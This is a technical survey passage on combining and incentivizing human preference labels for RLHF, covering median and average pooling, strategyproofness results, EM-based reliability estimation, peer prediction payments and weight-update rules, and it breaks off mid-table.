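The median discards information, so it can be less accurate than the average. For a large panel with independent, normally distributed errors, its variance is about 57% higher. But a single extreme report has little effect on it. If the outcome is 1 and the reports are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, the median has a squared error of 0.04 and the average 0.13.

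The median's regret can also grow linearly. Hao and Duan's proof again uses one perfect labeler among others who are badly wrong. If two labelers are always wrong and one is always right, the median's loss is 1 in every round, compared with 0.44 for the average of the same three reports.

No other rule without a memory can avoid this. Suppose one labeler is always right and another always wrong, both report with complete certainty, and the outcomes are fair coin tosses. In every round one labeler reports 1 and the other reports 0, and these reports alone don't show who is right. If the rule outputs 0.5, it loses 0.25 each time. If it favors the first labeler, it loses less when that labeler is the accurate one and more when the other is. In at least one of these two cases, its average loss is 0.25 or more per round, while the best labeler loses nothing. A rule that tracks accuracy could identify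 the right labeler after a single round.

### Two accounts of whether the median is truthful

Hao and Duan's two papers disagree about whether the median is truthful. The 2024 paper calls it untruthful, treating it as a weighted average that gives all the weight to the labeler in the middle. Labelers want weight, so each wants to be in the middle. In the example above, the labeler who believes 0.9 is never selected if they report honestly, but might be if they report 0.5.

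The proof also shows that any number is an equilibrium if all labelers report it, however far it is from what any of them believes. If all the others report some number x, a labeler who reports anything else cannot be the median and gets nothing, while one who also reports x has an equal chance of being selected, so copying the others is the best response.

In the 2026 paper, Hao and Duan cite Moulin and describe the median as a common way to elicit truthful reports. In their lemma about the median, they claim only that its regret is linear, and they stress that it does not give the most accurate labeler full weight even when all reports are truthful. Yet the paper's conclusion again lists the median among the untruthful methods, without a new argument.

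Both results about truthfulness can be correct because they concern different motives. A labeler who wants the pooled report to be near their own belief should be honest under the median, while one who is rewarded for being selected should guess what the others will report. The median gives labelers no reason to want to be selected unless the developer rewards the middle labeler. The 2024 argument also fits poorly with the rest of that paper's model, where a labeler's weight in a round depends on earlier reports. Under the median, who is in the middle depends on the current reports and can change from one pair to the next.

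### Labelers who want to steer the trained model

Moulin's theorem covers a single number, such as the pooled probability for one pair. But a labeler who cares about the finished model tries to influence many aspects of its behavior at once. Kleine Buening and colleagues study this problem in a setting where nobody checks the labels against an outcome. Each of k labelers receives a fixed set of n comparisons and picks a winner in each. The system trains once, on all the data.

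The model assumes that a known function $\phi$ describes each response to a prompt by d features, such as its level of detail or its warmth. Labeler i has a private coefficient for each feature, and their reward is the sum

$$r_i(x,y) = \theta_{i,1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + \theta_{i,d}\,\phi_d(x,y)$$

An honest labeler picks winners at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula and their true coefficients. A strategic labeler answers as if their coefficients were different. The developer wants to maximize the labelers' average reward, calculated from their true coefficients.

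Labelers can exaggerate their preferences here even though they never report a number. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeler whose rewards for two responses differ by 0.25 picks the better one 56% of the time, and a labeler whose rewards differ by 5 picks it 99% of the time. A labeler can therefore feign a strong preference by picking the better response more often than their true rewards predict.

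In the paper's simplest example, the model can give one of two responses, each scored on two features, called detail and warmth here. Response *a* scores 0.5 on both, and response *b* scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. The first labeler cares only about detail and the second only about warmth, each with a coefficient of 1. With honest labels, *a* earns a total of 1 and *b* earns 0.75, so a system that maximizes the total picks *a*. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the apparent total for *a* drops to 0.5 while *b* stays at 0.75, so the system picks *b*. The first labeler's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0. A similar lie works against a method that maximizes the reward of the worst-off labeler.

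A lie can reduce the total reward by far more than the liar gains. Suppose four of five labelers value only the first feature, each with a coefficient of 0.25, and the fifth values only the second, with a coefficient of 1. Response *a* scores almost 1 on the first feature and 0 on the rest. Response *b* scores 0 on the first and 0.01 on the second. It also scores very slightly more on a third feature, which nobody values, than *a* scores on the first. If everyone reports honestly, *a* wins with a total reward of almost 1. If the fifth labeler pretends to value only the third feature, with a coefficient of 1, *b* narrowly wins. The liar gains 0.01 and the total falls to 0.01. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number brings the total arbitrarily close to zero.

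Kleine Buening and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) call this arbitrarily large misalignment. The proof uses the sum of the labelers' rewards, although the paper defines the developer's goal as their average. Because coefficients have an upper limit, one liar can outweigh only a limited total of others' preferences, and the loss per labeler shrinks as the panel grows. In this example, a single lie destroys nearly all of the available benefit because the four honest labelers have only mild preferences. It could not do so if all four cared as strongly as the liar pretends to.

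### Why strategyproofness can cost a factor of k

A developer who responds by using only strategyproof methods can end up with a model k times worse than the best one, as noted earlier. To prove this, Kleine Buening and colleagues turn an election into a training problem. The problem has one prompt, and each possible response is a candidate with its own feature. Each labeler's reward is 1 for their favorite response, just under 1 for their second choice, and almost nothing for the others. If the training method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule that elects whichever response the trained model gives.

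The voting theorem mentioned earlier, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, then leaves only dictatorships and rules restricted to two responses. Suppose the dictator's favorite is everyone else's last choice, while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favorite. The dictatorship picks the dictator's favorite, for a total reward of about 1, although the second choice would have earned almost k. A rule restricted to two responses fails when all the labelers agree that a third is better.

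A training method may also use chance. Allan Gibbard showed in 1978 that a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules restricted to two candidates. For lotteries, the proof uses an example in which every labeler has a different favorite but all share the same second choice. With five labelers, the shared second choice would score almost 5 in total, but no dictator would pick it. With enough candidates, the two-candidate rules will rarely pick it either, so the expected total is about 1.

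If rewards are never negative, the developer can achieve this bound by picking a labeler at random and training on that labeler's answers alone. Each labeler then has a one-in-k chance of getting their ideal model, so the expected average is at least 1/k of the best possible. The theorem describes the worst combination of tastes, and labelers who mostly agree would lose much less.

### The pessimistic median

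The median-based method with which Kleine Buening and colleagues escape this result is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. It uses maximum likelihood estimates (MLEs), the coefficients that make a labeler's observed choices most probable. It has five steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's coefficients from that labeler's own n comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of coefficients that the data cannot rule out. The range narrows as n grows.
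3. Take one set of coefficients from each labeler's range and compute the median separately for each feature. Do this for every possible selection, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. For each candidate model, find its expected reward under the least favorable of these medians.
5. Choose the model for which this worst-case reward is highest.

The last two steps are the pessimism that the name refers to. They stop the system from choosing a model that looks good only because the data contain little information about it.

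With enough data the ranges shrink to points, and the median does the main work, as in this example with three labelers:

| | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Labeler 3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average if labeler 1 feigns 5 and −5 | 1.73 | −1.37 |
| Median if labeler 1 feigns 5 and −5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Labeler 1's lie shifts the average enough to change the model's target from warm to cold, but it doesn't change the median.

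Taking the median of each feature's coefficient does not by itself guarantee truthful reporting. The proof also assumes that the developer can set every feature independently, so that the achievable combinations form a box. The best model then has each feature at its maximum if the median coefficient is positive and at its minimum if it is negative. Since only the sign of the median matters, a labeler who wants more warmth can never get it by pretending to want less.

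Without the box assumption, a labeler can gain by lying. Suppose the model must be either detailed or warm. The three labelers' coefficients are 1, 0.7 and 0.2 for detail, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5 for warmth. The medians are 0.7 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, so the system chooses detail. The second labeler slightly prefers warmth. If they report 0 for detail, its median falls to 0.2 and the system chooses warmth, which lowers the total reward from 1.9 to 1.4. The assumption is a strong one because real responses routinely involve such trade-offs, for example between being thorough and being brief.

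Even with the box, honesty is only approximately best, because estimates from limited data can have the wrong sign. With constants and logarithms left out, the guarantees are

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{shortfall from the best model} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*} k \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The factor $\kappa_i$ is large when labeler i's comparisons provide little information about some behavior the model could adopt. It accounts for every possible behavior because a lie could push the model towards any of them. In contrast, $\kappa^{*}$ depends only on how informative the comparisons are about the best model. Halving the possible gain from lying takes four times as many comparisons per labeler. The remaining incentive to lie is mostly harmless. A labeler might still overstate a coefficient to protect its sign from estimation error,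 but that doesn't weaken the guarantee on the model.

Increasing the number of labelers from 10 to 100 shrinks the first term of the second guarantee by a factor of about three but multiplies its second term by ten. To cancel that increase, each labeler would have to judge 100 times as many pairs.

The first term also depends on a lemma that the median comes close to the average as the number of labelers grows, which fails if tastes are lopsided. Suppose 60% of labelers have a coefficient of 0.1 for some feature and 40% have −1. The median is 0.1 and the average is −0.34, and the gap remains however many labelers join. The algorithm turns the feature fully up, although turning it fully down would give the highest average reward. The claim that the algorithm converges to the best model therefore requires tastes to be roughly symmetric around their average. The median keeps labelers from gaining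 by overstating how much they care, but for the same reason it gives no extra weight to a minority that really does care more.

### Votes, menus and random labelers

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, keep the linear rewards but set aside estimating them from noisy labels. They find that any strategyproof way of combining known tastes must work like a menu. For each labeler, the other labelers' reports determine which model behaviors are on offer, and the method picks that labeler's favorite among them.

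The earlier examples fit the same description. If four labelers report 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the fifth can move the median anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, and reporting honestly always gives the value in that range closest to their belief. If four labelers report 0.4, the fifth can move an equal average anywhere from 0.32 to 0.52. A labeler who honestly reports 0.6 gets 0.44 rather than the 0.52 they would prefer, so they have a reason to lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that nobody has found an explicit list of all strategyproof methods of this kind, a long-standing open problem even for ordinary lotteries over a few alternatives.

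They do identify two families. In the first, labelers vote separately on every choice the model will face, for example by majority. Only the direction of each vote counts, so labelers gain nothing by exaggerating, and a vote on one choice doesn't affect any other. The trained model doesn't have to follow every vote, but it must match their combined effect on the features. Majority voting has the same weakness as the median, because a majority with a mild preference overrides a minority with much more at stake.

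The second family is the random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen labeler. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can have the same expected effect as this random choice. They also show that ordinary RLHF on pooled labels amounts to a random dictatorship if labelers always pick the response they prefer and each labeler supplies the same share of the labels for every kind of question. If 70% of labelers prefer the first response, 70% of the labels favor it, and a model that reproduces those proportions behaves on average like a randomly chosen labeler. Under these conditions, pooled labels are strategyproof because labelers can report only which response they prefer, not how strongly they prefer it.

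This depends on the model reproducing the proportions, but developers usually train a model to earn high scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that training can turn a small gap in scores into a large shift in how often the model gives each response. If the model always gives the top-scoring response, labelers can manipulate it even if they only choose between pairs of responses.

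*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) draws on work by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that reward models in standard RLHF implicitly rank responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how many rivals each candidate beats on each ballot. Suppose two labelers rank four responses B, A, C, D and a third ranks them A, B, C, D. B scores 8 and A scores 7, so B wins. If the third labeler falsely reverses two comparisons, claiming that C and D are both better than B, B's score drops to 6 and A wins.

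## Judging labelers by agreement with one another

Developers never get a checked outcome for most of the questions they ask labelers. The labels still contain some evidence about accuracy, because careful labelers tend to reach the same answer while guesses vary. A developer can use that evidence to weight labelers or to pay them, but labelers who understand the method can exploit it in either case.

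### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It treats the right answer to each question as unknown, and assumes that each labeler has fixed error rates and makes mistakes independently of the others. It then searches for the answers and error rates that together make the observed labels most probable.

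If the developer knew the accuracies, finding the likely answers would be easy, and the reverse is also true. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess at the accuracies and alternates between the two problems. In the simplest version, labeler $j$ is right with probability $a_j$, and either response is equally likely to be the better one. The expectation step, or E-step, turns the labels on a pair into odds that the first response is better:

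$$\text{odds} = \prod_{j \text{ chose the first}} \frac{a_j}{1-a_j} \;\times \prod_{j \text{ chose the second}} \frac{1-a_j}{a_j}$$

The maximization step, or M-step, sets each labeler's accuracy to the average probability that their labels were right. The E-step then runs again with the new accuracies, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stabilize.

Suppose three labelers judge the same 20 pairs. They all agree on 12. C disagrees with the other two on 5 pairs, B on 2, and A on 1. If each labeler starts with an estimated accuracy of 0.7, the odds that a unanimous judgment is right are (0.7/0.3)³, or 12.7 to 1, a probability of 0.93. On a split pair, two opposing votes cancel out, so the majority is right with probability 0.7 and the lone labeler with probability 0.3. A agreed with everyone on 12 pairs, was in the majority on 7 and stood alone on 1, so A's new estimated accuracy is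 (12 × 0.93 + 7 × 0.7 + 0.3) / 20 = 0.82.

| | Start | After 1 cycle | After 2 cycles | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy of B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy of C | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Probability that B and C are right on the pair where A stood alone | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.21 |

By the end, EM gives A so much weight that A's label prevails on the one pair where B and C both disagreed with A, which could never happen under a majority vote. The only evidence for A's high rating is agreement with the other labelers. A matched B on 17 pairs and C on 14, while B and C matched each other on 13. With only 20 pairs, these differences could easily be due to chance.

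Each cycle makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, but EM can stop at a suboptimal solution. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which applies EM to preference labels from a chatbot's users, notes that the general theory guarantees only a stationary point, where further cycles change nothing. The stationary point EM reaches depends on the starting guess.

Dawid and Skene's full model replaces the single accuracy with a table for each labeler that gives the probability of each label given each right answer, so it can account for a labeler's habits. If a labeler declares a tie on 40% of the pairs that have a clear winner, EM counts that labeler's ties as weak evidence of a real tie. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) says the model outperforms majority voting when labelers have different error patterns. It also describes an extension called GLAD, in which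 the chance of a right label is $\sigma$ of the labeler's ability times the item's easiness. A labeler with an ability of 2 would be right 95% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1.5 and 55% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.1. The extension matters when some labelers get harder pairs than others.

### What reliability estimates add on preference data

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, build reliability into the Bradley–Terry model. They multiply the gap between two items' scores by the labeler's competence $\beta_s$, a number between −1 and 1:

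$$P(\text{labeler } s \text{ prefers } w \text{ to } l) = \sigma\big(\beta_s (r_w - r_l)\big)$$

When two items' scores differ by 2, a labeler with a competence of 1 picks the better item 88% of the time, one with a competence of 0.25 picks it 62% of the time, and one with a competence of 0 guesses. A labeler with a competence of −1 picks the worse item 88% of the time, so the method can still learn from that labeler by reversing the labels. The algorithm estimates all scores and competences together using a form of EM. It introduces a hidden variable for each comparison, which turns the logistic formula into a quadratic one. It can then solve exactly for the competences with the scores fixed, then for the scores with the competences fixed.

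On a public dataset in which 4,091 people judged which of two faces was older, estimating labelers' reliability raised accuracy from 79.01% for the plain Bradley–Terry model to 79.21%. The gain was small partly because the dataset's creators had already removed people who failed test questions with large age gaps. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated labelers who guessed, always favored one side of the screen or deliberately gave wrong answers, so that these made up 44% of the total, the methods that estimate reliability held up much better than those that don't. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, the new algorithm reached 69.6% and an older one, CrowdBT, reached 70.0%, compared with 68.0% for plain Bradley–Terry. Estimating reliability therefore helps mainly when some labelers are bad. When data were sparse and none of the simulated labelers was adversarial,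 it did slightly worse than ignoring reliability, because each estimate added noise.

Each photograph in the face dataset also appears in about 55 comparisons, so the algorithm can judge two labelers against each other even if they never saw the same pair. A language model's response typically appears in only one pair, and if that pair has only one label, there is no agreement to measure. *Users as Annotators* cites work on this problem by Khetan and colleagues (2017), who combine estimates of labelers' quality with a model trained to predict the labels.

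Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the full Dawid–Skene model directly to RLHF. Each label marks one of the two responses as better or the pair as a tie. After running EM, they drop the pairs whose most probable answer is a tie. They then weight the training loss on each remaining pair more heavily the more the reliable labelers agree. On MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs and 227 labelers, the average estimated reliability was 0.646. The very low scores came mostly from labelers with only a few labels, so they reflect too little data rather than carelessness.

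The effects on the trained models were mostly positive but uneven. With DPO on MultiPref, the correction raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%. The biggest improvements came with SimPO, a method related to DPO that had trained badly on some of the data without the correction.

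These gains may not have come from knowing who is reliable. Dropping the pairs on which labelers had reported the least confidence raised the Llama model's score to 45.2%, about half of the improvement. The method also declared 29% of pairs ties, compared with 12% under ordinary pooling, so it trained on a smaller and less disputed set. It also helped on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its labelers. There, Huang and colleagues treated everyone who supplied the first listed label for a pair as one labeler, everyone who supplied the second as another, and so on. They argue that these stand-ins differ systematically in how they score. But a stand-in's reliability score may not describe any actual person, so it would be of no use for deciding whom to pay or keep. They also say that their reliability scores don't penalize labelers for getting ambiguous pairs. Since their statistical model has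 no term for difficulty, this seems right only for pairs that EM classifies as ties.

On questions of taste, labelers count as reliable in this sense when they agree with the majority. If 70% of labelers like brisk replies and 30% like warm ones, EM will rate the second group as less accurate, however carefully they read. Huang and colleagues say that the hidden answer is a statistical summary of the labels and needn't be objectively correct, but giving more weight to labelers who agree with the majority will still amplify the most common taste.

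Some developers decide for themselves whose judgments labelers should agree with. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI selected labelers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI usually rejected candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. It said openly that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences, so agreement with the researchers was the right test for that purpose.

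### Copying the majority

A system that trains in rounds can run EM as labels arrive. In each round, the E-step uses the labelers' current estimated accuracies to estimate the correct answers for the new items, and the M-step adds the results to each labeler's running record without revisiting old labels. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) describes a related method that requires less computation, which adjusts an evaluator's trust score by how far its ratings deviate from the consensus. Under both methods, labelers who want more weight benefit from reporting what they expect the others to report.

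Hao and Duan use this to prove that EM weighting is not truthful. In their version, the system starts as if every labeler already had some right and wrong answers on record. Suppose there are five labelers, each starting with 7 right answers and 3 wrong ones, for an assumed accuracy of 0.7. If the probability that a labeler's new label is right is $g$, their next weight is $(7 + g)/11$. The proof covers any panel size and any assumed accuracy above one half.

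If all five labelers report 1, meaning that the first response is better, the odds that it is better are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or 69 to 1, which is a probability of 0.986. The fifth labeler's weight becomes 7.986/11 = 0.726. If only the fifth reports 0, that report cancels out one of the others, and the probability that the first response is better is 0.927. The fifth labeler then has a 0.073 probability of being right, and their weight becomes 7.073/11 = 0.643. Agreeing with the majority therefore gives the fifth labeler 0.083 more weight, whatever they believe.

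The proof compares copying with truthful reporting, but it defines truthful reporting oddly. EM takes labels of 0 or 1, while beliefs are probabilities, so Hao and Duan define a truthful labeler as one who draws the label at random from their belief. A labeler with a belief of 0.6 would report 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. Their expected weight is 0.6 × 0.726 + 0.4 × 0.643 = 0.693, and always reporting 1 would raise it by 0.033. Under this definition, always reporting 1 is untruthful, but most people would say that a labeler who thinks the first response is probably better and picks it is being honest. For beliefs above one half, then, the example doesn't show that anyone gains by being dishonest in the ordinary sense.

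The objection does not apply when the labeler's belief is below one half. A labeler with a belief of 0.2 would naturally choose the second response, which gives them a weight of 0.643. Choosing the first, which they think is probably worse, gives them a weight of 0.726. The gain is somewhat smaller on Hao and Duan's definition, at 0.066, because their truthful labeler would sometimes have chosen the first response anyway.

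The example also assumes that the fifth labeler knows what the others will report. Suppose they know only that each of the other four honestly gives the right label 70% of the time, independently. With a belief of 0.2, they expect any one of the others to choose the first response with probability 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38. The majority will then probably choose the second response, so the fifth labeler should choose it too. Honesty can therefore be an equilibrium under EM, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it alone. But the example does show that EM lacks the stronger property that Hao and Duan want from their own rule, that honesty is best whatever the others do. In practice, labelers may well be able to guess the majority's answer without reading carefully, for instance if most people favor the longer response.

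### When the majority is consistently wrong

EM can fail even if no labeler is strategic. Hao and Duan show this by returning to a panel with one perfect labeler, where the others now always choose the wrong response. EM starts by assuming that every labeler is better than chance, so it favors the majority's answer, rates the majority as accurate, and gives their answers more weight in the next round. The system is therefore wrong on every pair, and regret grows by 1 per round.

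More data wouldn't help, because these labels are equally consistent with the majority always being right and with it always being wrong. Shejole and colleagues' model has the same ambiguity, since reversing the sign of every score and every competence leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Choosing between the two explanations requires something other than the labels, usually the assumption that most labelers are competent. That assumption is reasonable for most panels, but this example was constructed to violate it.

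In a milder but more worrying case, two of five labelers are experts who are always right. The other three are right on 80% of pairs, but on the remaining 20% they all fall for the same confident-sounding error. If EM starts with an accuracy of 0.7 for everyone, it ends up rating the three at nearly 100% and the experts at 80%, the reverse of their true accuracies. This solution even has a higher likelihood than the true one, because the model assumes independent errors, which makes two labelers being wrong together more probable than three. Majority voting would get the same pairs wrong, but it wouldn't also lower the experts' ratings for later rounds.

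A few known answers can correct this. *VGGSounder* (2025), which labels what can be seen and heard in video clips, used a trusted set of annotations to fix the answers on those items during EM and to set each labeler's starting error rates from their record on them. In the example with two experts, a handful of known pairs of the kind the other three labelers get wrong would be enough to show who was right.

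### Paying for agreement, and how to correct it

Peer prediction rules pay a labeler based on how their report compares with other labelers' reports. They are meant to make honesty worthwhile when nobody can check the answer. The obvious rule, a fixed sum for each match with another labeler, doesn't achieve this.

Suppose the first response comes from a newer model and is better in 80% of pairs, and everyone knows this. Each labeler who reads a pair forms an impression of which response is better, and that impression is right 70% of the time. The developer wants labelers to report their impressions, since it already knows the 80% figure. Two honest labelers agree on 58% of pairs. But impressions favor the first response in 62% of pairs, so a labeler who always picks the first response without reading matches an honest colleague 62% of the time. If both labelers do this, they agree on every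 pair, but their labels give the developer no new information.

Judging labelers by plain agreement causes a problem when a labeler's impression goes against the common view. A labeler whose reading favors the second response still thinks, after allowing for the 80% figure, that the first is better with probability 0.63, so they have no reason to report what they saw.

Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) corrects for this by asking each labeler a second question, what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the labelers predicted:

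$$\text{score for an answer} = \ln \frac{\text{share of labelers who gave it}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

The average is a geometric mean, and labelers earn a separate score for accurate predictions. The method relies on people's tendency to expect their own view to be more common than others expect it to be. In the example, labelers whose impression favors the second response predict that 45% will choose it, while the rest predict 34%.

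On a pair where the second response is better, 70% of a large honest panel choose it, although the average prediction was 41%. Choosing it scores ln(0.70/0.41) = 0.53, and choosing the first scores −0.66. On a pair where the first response is better, choosing the first scores 0.11 and choosing the second scores −0.20. The labeler who favors the second response after reading the pair still thinks the first is better with probability 0.63. Reporting the second scores 0.63 × (−0.20) + 0.37 × 0.53 = 0.07 on average, and reporting the first scores −0.17. The labeler therefore expects a higher score from reporting honestly, even though the honest report will probably be in the minority.

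The original guarantee needs a very large panel, but preference datasets often have only three to five labelers per pair. Later variants work with a few labelers when there are only two possible answers. The second question also gives labelers more work on every pair.

Correlated agreement needs only the labels. It builds on *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), in which Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed subtracting the agreement that two people would reach without looking at the question. The developer compares two labelers on a pair that both judged, then compares one labeler's answer on one pair with the other's answer on a different pair. Matches on different pairs can come only from general habits, such as always favoring the first response. The score is the first kind of match minus the second:

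| What the two labelers do | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement on different pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report their impressions | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| One reports impressions, one always picks the first | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Both always pick the first | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both pick at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

When there are more than two possible labels, the rule counts any two labels as a match if they occur together more often than they would by chance. This suits the graded scales common in preference data, where one careful labeler often chooses "better" and another chooses "slightly better" for the same comparison.

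Honest labelers earn the most in this table, but only by a small margin. If the effort of reading a pair is worth a dollar to a labeler, the developer must pay about 20 dollars per point of score to make reading worthwhile. The score on any single pair is −1, 0 or 1, so the payment for it would be about −20, 0 or 20 dollars. Averaging over many pairs reduces this variation, but an average score of 0.05 is two standard errors above chance only after roughly 750 pairs.

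These calculations treat labelers as if they had worked out the best strategy in advance. Real labelers are more likely to try things and keep doing what pays. To see where that leads, let $d$ be the chance that a labeler picks the first response when their impression favors it, minus the chance that they pick it when their impression favors the second. It is 1 for an honest labeler, 0 for one who ignores the pair, and −1 for one who reverses every answer. In the example, the average correlated agreement score for labelers $i$ and $j$ is

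$$0.051 \times d_i \times d_j$$

If the others' labels are even slightly informative, every increase in a labeler's own $d$ raises their pay, so labelers who respond to pay should gradually become more honest, and the incentive strengthens as more of them do. But the incentive is weak at first. When colleagues have a $d$ of 0.2, full honesty earns 0.01 per pair, and with the same noise a labeler could work for months without noticing it. If the others ignore the pairs entirely, there is no incentive. A payment rule can also make labels honest without identifying whose honest labels are best. Hao and Duan object that peer prediction mechanisms are built for single decisions and don't guarantee that regret per round will vanish.

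### Bonuses and test questions

Research on paying RLHF labelers has mostly assumed that they want to save effort, whereas Hao and Duan assume that they want influence. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a labeler who reads some pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest. The developer wants to know what share of the pairs the labeler read carefully, but sees only the labels.

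The usual check is to have an expert label some of the same pairs, but this works poorly where tastes differ. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first response in each pair, and the expert and the labeler are both ordinary members of that population. A careful labeler then agrees with the expert 58% of the time and a guesser 50%, so telling them apart reliably takes about 300 checks. Liu and colleagues propose checking labelers against themselves. A careful labeler with settled tastes who sees the same pair twice should choose the same response almost every time, while a guesser will do so only half the time, so this method needs far fewer checks. It can't detect a consistent bad habit, such as always picking the longer response. It may also screen out people with different views, a problem Ghafouri and colleagues encountered when they removed inconsistent labelers.

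After measuring effort, the developer must decide how to pay for it. A bonus for passing a threshold is simple, but labelers then have a reason to do just enough to pass. As the developer checks more labels, the test becomes more precise, and a labeler can safely aim closer to the pass mark. How Humans Help LLMs compares each payment rule with an ideal in which the developer sees effort directly. With $n$ checked labels, the shortfall from this ideal shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for a threshold bonus and $1/n$ for pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Going from 25 to 100 checks cuts the shortfall to about 42% of its original size with the bonus and to 25% with steadily rising pay. No payment rule shrinks the shortfall at a faster rate than $1/n$.

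Test questions with known answers, called golden questions, give the developer a more reliable way to judge labelers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. They find candidates by running a reward model over unlabeled pairs and keeping those on which it is most certain. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, the reward model matched the human label on more than 90% of the pairs in its most certain tenth. Human experts can then remove mistakes. The paper suggests using between a few tens and about a hundred golden questions, because a small set leaves the system open to attack by labelers.

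The researchers tested this with 90 people on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants. Some got golden questions chosen by the reward model, and others got questions with an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. In each group, the researchers compared people who answered all the test questions correctly with those who missed at least one. The accuracy gap on the remaining pairs was larger with the golden questions, so they were better at identifying careful labelers. The experiment compared two kinds of test question, so it doesn't show how much a bonus improves labelers' work.

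The questions with the clearest answers are usually the easiest, so a labeler who reads every pair quickly, answers the obvious ones and guesses on the close ones will pass a test made of them. But an additional careful judgment is worth most on close pairs. A developer could include harder questions with answers agreed by experts, but a careful labeler may reasonably disagree with those answers.

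### Collusion and uninformative equilibria

Peer prediction can make honesty an equilibrium without making it the only one. If every labeler always picks the first response, correlated agreement pays each of them zero. A labeler who alone starts reading the responses still earns zero for the extra effort, because the others' labels contain no information to match. If all the labelers switched to honesty together, they would earn more, but they would be better off only if the pay covered the effort of reading.

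Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, address this problem for RLHF with a model in which labelers choose how hard to work and whether to tell the truth. They want a payment rule to have three properties, one of which is that uninformed reporting is not an equilibrium. They propose a rule called Acyclic Peer Agreement and hope to prove that it has all three.

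Collusion is harder to prevent, because labelers can agree on something that varies from pair to pair. Suppose they all pick the longer response, which comes first in half of the pairs. Their labels then always match on a shared pair and match half the time on different pairs, so their correlated agreement score is 0.5. Honest labelers in the earlier example earn only 0.05, and they have to read the responses. Bayesian truth serum also relies on labelers forming their answers separately. Labelers can collude without talking to one another if each of them pastes the pairs into the same chatbot and copies its choice, and EM would then rate them as the most accurate on the panel.

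No score that uses only the labels can rule out a shared shortcut, because labelers who share a shortcut can produce the same pattern of labels as labelers who share an insight. Test questions can expose a shortcut such as preferring the longer response, if the shorter response is clearly better in enough of them. They will be less effective at catching labelers who copy a chatbot, because the chatbot is likely to get the clear questions right, especially if a reward model chose those questions for being clear.

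## Judging labelers by checked outcomes

If the system receives the right answer to each pair after the round, it can grade labelers directly instead of inferring their accuracy from their agreement with one another. The only labeler who is right then gains influence instead of losing it. Still, nobody knows in advance whose record will be best, and a short record is partly luck. We assume for now that every labeler reports honestly, so finding the best one is purely a learning problem.

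### The update rule

In both of their papers, Hao and Duan have the system multiply each labeler's weight, at the end of every round, by a number that depends on how wrong the labeler was:

$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t \left(1 - \alpha L_i^t\right)$$

Here $L_i^t$ is the squared error of labeler $i$ in round $t$, averaged over the round's pairs, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Weights never rise, so a labeler gains influence when its weight falls more slowly than the others'. A perfect round leaves a weight unchanged, and with a step size of 0.2 the worst possible round reduces it by 20%.

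Suppose three labelers each start with a weight of 1 and report 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on a single pair, and the outcome is 1. The table shows the effect of one round, and of fifty rounds in which each labeler's distance from the outcome stays the same.

| Labeler | Report | Squared error | Weight after 1 round | Share after 1 round | Weight after 50 rounds | Share after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
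| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.998 | 35.2% | 0.905 | 82.1% |
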